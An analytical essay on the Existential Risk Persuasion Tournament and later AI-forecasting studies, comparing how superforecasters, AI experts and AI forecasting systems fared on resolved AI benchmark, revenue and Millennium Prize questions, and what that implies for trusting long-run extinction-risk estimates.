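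For larger sums, the probability matters again. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* starts from the superforecasters' 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which implies about 7.1 million expected deaths worldwide, including 0.3 million in the United States. If each American life is worth $7 million and the future is discounted at 3% a year, the US government should be willing to pay $8.4 billion to cut this risk by a hundredth, from 0.73% to about 0.723%. The calculation is rough, and its author had not checked the workings.

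So even the superforecasters' low forecast can justify a lot of spending, if someone can find ways to reduce the risk at that price. Since the benefit is proportional to the probability, the AI experts' 5% would raise the spending limit to about $58 billion. Both groups should support a measure that achieves this reduction for $5 billion and oppose one that costs $100 billion, but they should disagree about one that costs $30 billion. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts gives a limit of about $33 billion, so the $30 billion measure would be worth funding. The geometric mean of the odds gives about $22 billion, so it would not be.

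Hadshar quotes a sceptic in the 2023 follow-up who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". That is a good argument for any precaution that would be justified at 1%, but a poor one for halting AI development for decades. A halt could mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth, so it might be justified at 25% but not at 1%.

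## How the short-run AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, several of the XPT's short-run questions about AI had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of them that September. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off.

### The four AI results

FRI reports on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and on one contest designed for people:

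- MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The AI has to work out each answer itself, without a list to choose from.
- MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from secondary school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students.

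XPT participants forecast the best AI score on the benchmarks in 2024 and 2030. They also forecast the year in which an AI would first reach the Olympiad gold-medal standard, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
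| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH from the first stage. In July 2022 a new model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023) points out in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters' first forecasts nevertheless gave only a 5% chance of a record above 55% in 2024. The AI experts avoided this mistake, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva in time, and their final median for 2024 was 80%.

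The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited an earlier forecasting error as a reason not to underestimate progress again. Steinhardt had been paying people to forecast the same benchmarks since 2021, and in the first round they expected a MATH score of 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%.

A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public, and so declined to answer the MMLU question. This fits the argument that employees of AI companies are best placed to predict progress, though here the knowledge did not improve anyone's forecast.

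### From percentiles to probabilities

FRI inferred the probabilities in the table from participants' forecasts. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that participants answered numerical questions by giving their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A person's 75th percentile is the value they think the result has a 75% chance of falling below. FRI had to fill in the gaps between these values to work out what probability someone gave to the actual score.

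Suppose Maya's 75th percentile for a test is 80 and her 95th is 92, and the best score turns out to be 88. Her answers put the chance of a score that high between 5% and 25%. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives about 12%, while a smooth curve would give a slightly different number. If the best score had been 97, her answers would put the chance below 5%, and any more precise figure would depend on the curve chosen. The Olympiad figures, especially the superforecasters' 2.3%, therefore probably depend more on the method than the others do.

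The table compares how likely each group thought unusually high scores were by 2024. A small difference in median forecasts can become a large ratio between such probabilities, which can explain why the table shows gaps when the 2023 report on the tournament found that the groups' benchmark forecasts barely differed. That report compared median forecasts for 2030, by which time both groups expected scores near the tests' maximum.

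For example, suppose two groups' forecasts are bell curves with similar medians, 75% and 80%, and the same standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the result is 93%, the first group's forecast gave a 3.6% chance of a score at least that high, and the second group's gave 9.7%, which is 2.7 times as much. Most of the ratios in the table are about this size, so the two groups may have given such different probabilities despite having fairly similar views of AI progress.

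### How strongly the results favour the experts

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move someone from one view towards another. It is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other. The calculation below uses FRI's figures but is not FRI's own.

If the four results were independent, their ratios could simply be multiplied:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

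Someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would then favour the experts by 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. But they were far from independent. All four came from general improvements in language models, and two were about mathematics. If one common cause drove them all, they should count as about one typical result, which would give odds of 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios. If the three benchmarks had one cause and the Olympiad another, the odds would be about 10 to 1.

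How much this matters depends on what a person believed beforehand. The table shows how confident two people should now be that the experts had the better view of AI's pace. One initially thought the experts and superforecasters were equally likely to have the better view, and the other was 80% confident in the superforecasters.

| Assumption | Ratio in the experts' favour | Started at 50% for the experts | Started at 20% for the experts |
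|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent results | 65 to 1 | 98% | 94% |
| Two independent results | 10 to 1 | 91% | 71% |
| One common cause | 3 to 1 | 74% | 41% |

The truth is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Even 3 to 1 may be slightly too high, because the probabilities are presumably for a score at least as high as the actual one, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. In the bell-curve example, the second group's chance of a score of 93% or more is 2.7 times the first group's, but its chance of a score very close to 93% is only 2.2 times as high.

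The experts did better than the superforecasters, but that does not mean their forecasts were good. If the results were independent, a third forecaster who had given each one a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by about 65 to 1 as well.

Another possible explanation for the experts' lead is that specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. On the XPT's climate questions, the same tendency would have made the experts less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups' forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were also too low, and the experts were further off.

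Most importantly, these odds are about the speed of AI progress, not directly about extinction. Judging by the survey after the tournament, a superforecaster who adopted the experts' AGI timeline would raise their estimate of extinction only slightly. To raise it much further, they would have to change their mind about what AI would do once it existed, and scores on a reading test provide little evidence about that.

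The next informative result may come in 2030, when FRI can resolve the question of whether Nick Bostrom says AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he says no, it will be only weak evidence against them, favouring the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%.

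### The cost of training and the price of computing

The XPT also asked how much developers would have spent on computing for the largest single AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Too few AI specialists answered to give a separate figure for them, so the experts' median covers experts of every kind. Researchers at Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. By that estimate, spending passed the superforecasters' median more than a year before the end of the forecast period.

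In their written reasons, some teams with lower forecasts noted that the cost of the largest experiments had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and added a modest amount to that figure. Others pointed to budget cuts at Meta and Google, or thought developers were running out of text to train on. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier model from DeepMind. Participants with higher forecasts thought rich companies would compete to build the best systems and would pay whatever that took.

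According to the full report on the tournament, the experts started with much higher forecasts for this question and lowered them after discussion. Hearing the other side's arguments made their forecasts less accurate.

In the long-run forecasts, spending keeps growing slowly. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculates that the superforecasters' medians imply spending that doubles every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, spending on the largest experiment would rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Epoch extrapolated from past trends that spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year, which would raise spending on the largest experiment from $60 million to $300 million in about three to six years.

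Some participants forecast that computing would cost more in the future than it already did, because they started from old data. Looking up a current price would have helped them more than better judgment about rare events. By 2023, the amount of computing a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

### Whether forecasters always underestimate AI

The record of AI forecasts before 2024 was mixed, so forecasters could not correct for their errors simply by assuming faster progress. Open Philanthropy published a review of Metaculus's AI questions that found no overall bias towards overestimating or underestimating progress. According to Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the site's median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, which was higher than the result of 69.6%. Steinhardt's guess a year earlier was also slightly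 too high.

The most detailed results for 2025 come from a survey in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. The publication AI Digest recruited them, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. So they were more worried about AI than even the XPT's AI experts. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

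| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
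| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at current rates | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the five benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They were reasonably calibrated, since between 70% and 87% of the ranges for each benchmark contained the answer.

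The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. They had sensible reasons for overestimating the SWE-bench score, and Epoch AI's reviewer was puzzled that it had not risen further. The reviewer had also overestimated progress on FrontierMath, having considered a forecast of 75% reasonable in May 2025. A single model, o3, had raised the record on that test from 2% to about 25% within a month of its release, and many people expected the next jumps to be as large.

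Respondents who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The survey shows that a fairly alarmed group can forecast a year of AI progress accurately, but not that the most worried people understand AI best.

The survey's questions about risk were closer to the subject of the XPT. Participants forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecast was a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many participants had doubted that AI could invent new kinds of threat, and apparently it still couldn't, but they had overlooked how much it could help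 a beginner with known ones.

### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen months.

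Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that FRI began in 2025. Todd joined in August that year and expected more from AI than most of the panel did.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
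| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at current rates | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

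The FRI panel's error on FrontierMath is hard to attribute to bad luck. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest group correctly forecast a score of 40% by the end of that year. In August, with more evidence available, most of FRI's carefully chosen panel forecast a score below 32% by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for such mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many people, Todd included, assumed it would slow to somewhere between the old rate and the new. They also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes about as long to rise from 2% to 4% as it later takes to rise from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

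Todd's review is less rigorous than FRI's study, because it is an informal selection of questions by someone who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. It also includes forecasts whose deadlines had not passed. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have been exceeded, but one that had not yet been reached might still come true, so reviewing forecasts early finds more underestimates than overestimates. For example, Todd suspects that the review's own guess of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 will turn out too high, but it could not yet be counted as an overestimate. This bias could explain the gap on revenue, but the gap on FrontierMath is much too large for it to explain.

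### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the summer of 2025, FRI asked the LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve another, or to help substantially in solving it. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) lists the 60% among its headline results. In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's AI agents had found the solution, and a computer had checked the proof.

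Panel members with low forecasts relied heavily on the base rate. One solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance that anyone would solve another problem by the end of 2027, so the experts' median of 10% was close to a forecast based on the human record alone. Some wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics. Members with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that a team working with its AI might solve one of the problems within about eighteen months. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and a rival of DeepMind solved it first, close to the suggested date.

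Superforecasters, experts and the public had all given similar forecasts, so this result doesn't show which of the two groups was more accurate. Individual experts differed more. A quarter of them gave a probability of 20% or more by 2027, and another quarter gave 3% or less. The result favours a forecast of 20% over one of 3% by nearly 7 to 1. Some low forecasts may have had little to do with AI, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and several people thought that this alone made the early dates almost impossible.

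The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes a superforecaster on the panel as saying that the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than others. He added that only people's accuracy would show how hard it had been.

Specialists outside the panel did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

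The 2054 figure is a reason not to treat the XPT experts' lead as proof that knowledge of AI is enough for accurate forecasting. Steinhardt noticed something similar on a smaller scale. In 2022, experts had seemed to underestimate progress even more than other forecasters did, but a year later they appeared to have done better. The first impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and carried small rewards. Steinhardt attributed part of the change to the extra effort and suggested that experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better at making them. The XPT's experts had months of discussion and bonuses for accuracy on these questions, so their record may be a poor guide to how well AI researchers forecast when they answer a survey in passing.

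### Abilities and effects

Forecasters have done better at predicting AI's effects on the wider economy. Most expected little change, as did Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". By October 2026, AI had not had a large effect on employment or economic output. The AI Digest group had expected public concern about technology to rise about three times as high as it did.

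AI's effects closer to the industry were larger than forecasters expected. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were unusually optimistic about the technology. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only about $19 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

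*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically, underestimated AI revenue but appears to have overestimated the overall pace of events. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Its writers later estimated that events as a whole had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

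## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecast to trust

The AI experts were better than the superforecasters at forecasting AI test scores. But after scoring the first XPT questions to resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far "provides limited evidence" about whose long-run forecasts, such as those for 2100, are most credible. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the superforecasters and the experts "might both be wrong", and that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events from people. Karger still wanted to publish the numbers so that people arguing about policy could say how much they disagreed with the numbers and why.

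Other people accept these cautions but rely on short-run records anyway, because they have nothing better. Clancy, whose study of faster science used the XPT, calls its forecasts the "gold standard" for the risk of a biological catastrophe but warns that they may be wrong. AI Impacts uses data from the Good Judgment Project to help decide "whose predictions to trust". Someone who has to act now can't wait until 2100, and a forecaster who badly misjudged the past three years may have misunderstood something that also matters for the next seventy.

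How useful a short-run record is for judging long-run forecasts depends on how quickly forecasting skill declines as the time horizon grows. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* tried to measure this using forecasts recorded on PredictionBook and elsewhere, but found too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. For instance, if ten-year forecasts score worse than one-year forecasts, that may only be because the ten-year questions were harder.

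The answer probably also varies by subject. AI Impacts points out that information about the weather goes out of date in days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades. Similarly, knowing how governments and companies tend to behave should stay useful for longer than knowing how the AI systems of 2022 worked. This slightly favors the superforecasters, but only if future AI leaves governments and companies behaving much as they do now.

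### How the groups scored on 38 questions

By mid-2025, FRI could score forecasts on 38 XPT questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Forecasters had given probabilities for some questions and prices, quantities or test scores for others. Raw errors in different units can't simply be averaged, so FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which show how far a score is from the middle compared with the usual spread of scores.

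On this scale, the most accurate group of XPT participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) describes the superforecasters and the experts as performing equally well overall.

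A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the questions measured some kind of skill or effort, and both groups had far more of it than the public.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Even the median forecast, which was much better than a typical individual's, showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule.

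Forecasts about climate technology show how a simple rule could be more accurate than the participants. Participants expected the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to fall quickly. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

The experts' results on climate technology therefore offset some of their lead on AI. The groups tied across all 38 questions, which is the relevant comparison if good judgment is general, but the experts were ahead on the AI questions, which are the ones to look at if judgment is specific to a subject. The scores cannot show which of these views is right.

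### The missing link with long-run risk

FRI also checked whether the more accurate individuals judged the long-run risks differently. It divided participants into four equal bands by short-run accuracy and compared the bands' median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two quantities have no linear relationship. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

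The most accurate short-run forecasters gave almost the same long-run estimates as the least accurate, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to prefer either side's forecast. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, the superforecasters' 0.38% would have looked better supported. Mostly high estimates would have favored the experts' 3%.

The public's answers fit this pattern. Members of the public were far less accurate than either group in the tournament, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was between the two groups' medians.

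The result also weakens an argument for low estimates. In both groups, the people who best predicted other forecasters' answers were less worried about AI than their colleagues. If this were because they understood the world better, the people who best predicted actual events should have been less worried too, but they were not. Predicting colleagues and predicting events may be fairly separate skills, or the scores on events may be too noisy to show the connection.

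### What a near-zero correlation can rule out

Luck weakens correlations. Researchers call a measure reliable if differences in it reflect real differences between people, and they express reliability as a share between 0 and 1. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation they can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

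Suppose that forecasting skill and worry about AI had a true correlation of −0.3, so that better forecasters tended to be less worried. Suppose the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.25, because so few questions had resolved, and the risk estimates had a reliability of 0.8. The expected observed correlation would then be −0.3 × √(0.25 × 0.8), or about −0.13. With 169 people, a correlation is significant by the usual standard only if it is at least 0.15 from zero, so FRI would more likely than not have missed this one. But a true correlation of −0.8 would have produced an observed correlation of about −0.36, which FRI would almost certainly have detected.

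The reliabilities here are invented, but the real accuracy scores were probably noisy. A Good Judgment Project participant estimated that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently good forecaster from a lucky one. Only 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and most participants had probably answered only some of them. Even 99 questions can be too few for a close contest. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions, but the 95% range ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI systems.

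Questions about unlikely events add little information when the events don't happen, because low probabilities score well whether or not the forecaster had good reasons for them.

Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI. People who expected fast progress did best on those, and they were probably more worried about AI than average. Many of the questions were about events that didn't happen, so people who gave low probabilities did best on them, and these people were probably less worried. The two tendencies could partly cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between accuracy and worry about AI, even if accuracy on the AI questions alone were a useful guide to AI risk.

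FRI's result therefore rules out a strong, simple link in which the best short-run forecasters mostly agree about the long run. It does not rule out a modest link in either direction, or a stronger one limited to AI. Readers can still treat a short-run record as the best evidence available, but on the XPT's evidence, that record should move them very little from one group's estimate towards the other's.

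### Why survival will barely help

One might hope that time will eventually settle the matter. But if AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the AI experts will have given it 97%. The likelihood ratio is

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who had thought the groups equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. To reach 95% confidence this way, they would need to see humanity survive about 110 such periods in a row, or about 8,600 years.

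The table applies the same calculation to the two groups' other forecasts about AI.

| Event caused by AI | If it does not happen, the ratio in the superforecasters' favour | If it happens, the ratio in the AI experts' favour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 1.003 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.04 | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.11 | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1.03 | 8 |

Both groups thought these events unlikely, so if they never happen, that will be only weak evidence about which group was right. A catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would be much stronger evidence. People who think the experts are too alarmed will therefore never get strong support from survival alone. They need other evidence, such as an explanation of why AI systems are safe or results on questions where the two sides make clearly different forecasts.

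### Percentages and odds

A test of whose risk estimates to trust also assumes that each person has a fairly definite estimate to report. FRI's survey of the public casts doubt on this. The median answer for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million when FRI asked for odds instead of a percentage and showed people examples of other events. That is a fall by a factor of 600,000, while the XPT's two groups differ by less than a factor of 10.

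When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's results, readers argued about whether the same thing could happen to skilled forecasters. One reader thought that asking for percentages draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and that the high estimates of AI risk might be little more than a product of the format. People mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where 5% is already low, and odds in settings like lotteries. Forecasters who only mean that extinction is possible but very unlikely may write down whatever number sounds like that in the format they are given.

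An FRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader agreed, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

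The tournament's other answers make such a large effect seem unlikely. Although FRI asked for percentages, both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, and the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%. They were clearly willing to give very small numbers when they believed them. But this doesn't show that they would have given the same figure for 2100 in another format.

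Another participant in the discussion suspected that the examples mattered more than the odds format, because many of the examples were very unlikely events. Researchers could test this by showing one group percentages that include very unlikely events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group odds for fairly common events, such as one in six for a particular roll of a die. If the first group gave much lower estimates of AI risk, the cause would be the examples, and if the second did, it would be the format.

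If a change of format can move someone's answer a long way, the risk estimates are noisy too, so even a real link between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates would be hard to detect.

### AI forecasters and the same doubt

By 2026 some AI systems were as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-run questions. These systems typically search for news, work out base rates and combine the answers of several models. FRI compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about real events. Superforecasters still had a modest lead in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger.

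Nine months later, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The institute could not reject the hypothesis that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters (p = 0.41). That system was also the first to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

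Metaculus's contests show the same trend. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. The professionals would lead by 0.26 points if they gave the correct answer a 50.13% probability and the AI systems gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 61% against 50%.

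Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly to FRI's claim. Its main points were these:

- FRI compared current AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, using a statistical adjustment to allow for the different questions.
- The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of how they normally achieve their accuracy.
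- Many of the questions were about things like sports results and temperature records, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does.
- AI systems might simply be copying market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

FRI had warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human record was thin. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that it came from 39 superforecasters who had forecast on a single day, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved.

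Dominus also examined the complaint about copying. The table gives scores on the market questions in August 2026. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answered 50% would score 50.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
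| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Of 527 forecasters tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close. So these questions mainly measure how much a forecaster can improve on an existing good estimate. Nobody has such an estimate for extinction from AI, so even an ability to improve on market prices might be of little use there.

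de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares the recent contests to exhibition matches, but had come to think that AI systems were close to the best people. A year earlier, de Neufville had expected their poor judgment to hold them back. They turned out to make up for it by doing in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. De Neufville has been working with one of the companies that build these systems.

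Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term and rich in data, while the longer-range ones were still pending. Of Good Judgment's complaints, this is the most relevant to the XPT, because the superforecasters' own reputation also rests mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so. If a good record on short-run questions isn't enough reason to trust an AI system on harder ones, it isn't enough reason to trust a person's forecast of extinction by 2100 either.

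The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main ranking because, it says, very short-run accuracy "isn't always correlated with actual forecasting ability".

Scott Alexander faced the question of whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts when he tried out two AI forecasters for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He asked them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring about the AI systems' reasoning, but all three may share the same mistakes, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

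Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. The AI forecasters gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. His political allies were putting most of their money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided the question was too unusual for these systems to judge well. He admitted it looked bad to reject the systems' advice the first time it challenged his views. His reason may be sound, but someone determined never to change their mind could give the same one.

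By November he saw the central task as learning how the skill declines on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes some of FRI's work on this. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Much of the XPT dispute is about a conditional question, namely how likely extinction is if advanced AI arrives. FRI is also testing forecasters on a computer game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can replay the game from the same point many times, change a single decision, and see how often each outcome occurs.

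Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have been weak at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Their strong general records did not make them accurate about AI's progress even a few months ahead.

Checking whether forecasting skill holds for events with a one in 1,000 chance would take many thousands of questions, far more than any panel of people would answer. An AI system could answer them all, so it might provide the first proper test of skill on rare events. The results would still provide little evidence of skill on events that are both rare and decades away.

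### What the questions resolving in 2030 could add

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the tournament. FRI can then compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight. It also wants to know whether people who do well over the longer period have different views of the long-run risks.

If short-run accuracy does not predict accuracy over eight years, it will be very hard to argue that it predicts accuracy over 78. If it does, the case for trusting it will be stronger, but 2100 will still be 70 years beyond the forecasts tested in 2030. A person could be good at forecasting how fast a known technology spreads and still have no idea what a new kind of AI would do.

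Some of the 2030 questions are closer to the main disagreement than the test scores were. FRI asked whether Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists, what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work, and what share of the American economy will come from software and information services. These should show something about AI's effects as well as its abilities. Other 2030 questions will hardly separate the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so their forecasts will turn out about equally accurate.

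The people who disagree most about AI risk do not expect events by 2030 to change their minds much. In FRI's 2023 study, sceptical and concerned participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts. The two sides started about 25 percentage points apart, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that they expected the answer to the best single question to close only about one point of that gap.

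## Why months of argument changed so few minds

The XPT's participants argued for months and were rewarded for persuading each other, but the AI experts' median forecast for extinction still ended up about eight times the superforecasters'. Poor discussion is one possible reason, though a much better discussion that FRI arranged for 22 people in 2023 brought the two sides only slightly closer. FRI's researchers later suggested that people look for evidence that supports their existing beliefs when nobody will soon check their forecasts. Alternatively, the two sides may have started from different but reasonable assumptions that argument alone could not change.

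### Dropout and tired discussions

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament. The two groups met only in the third stage, and by then many of the experts who might have explained their fears to the superforecasters had probably left.

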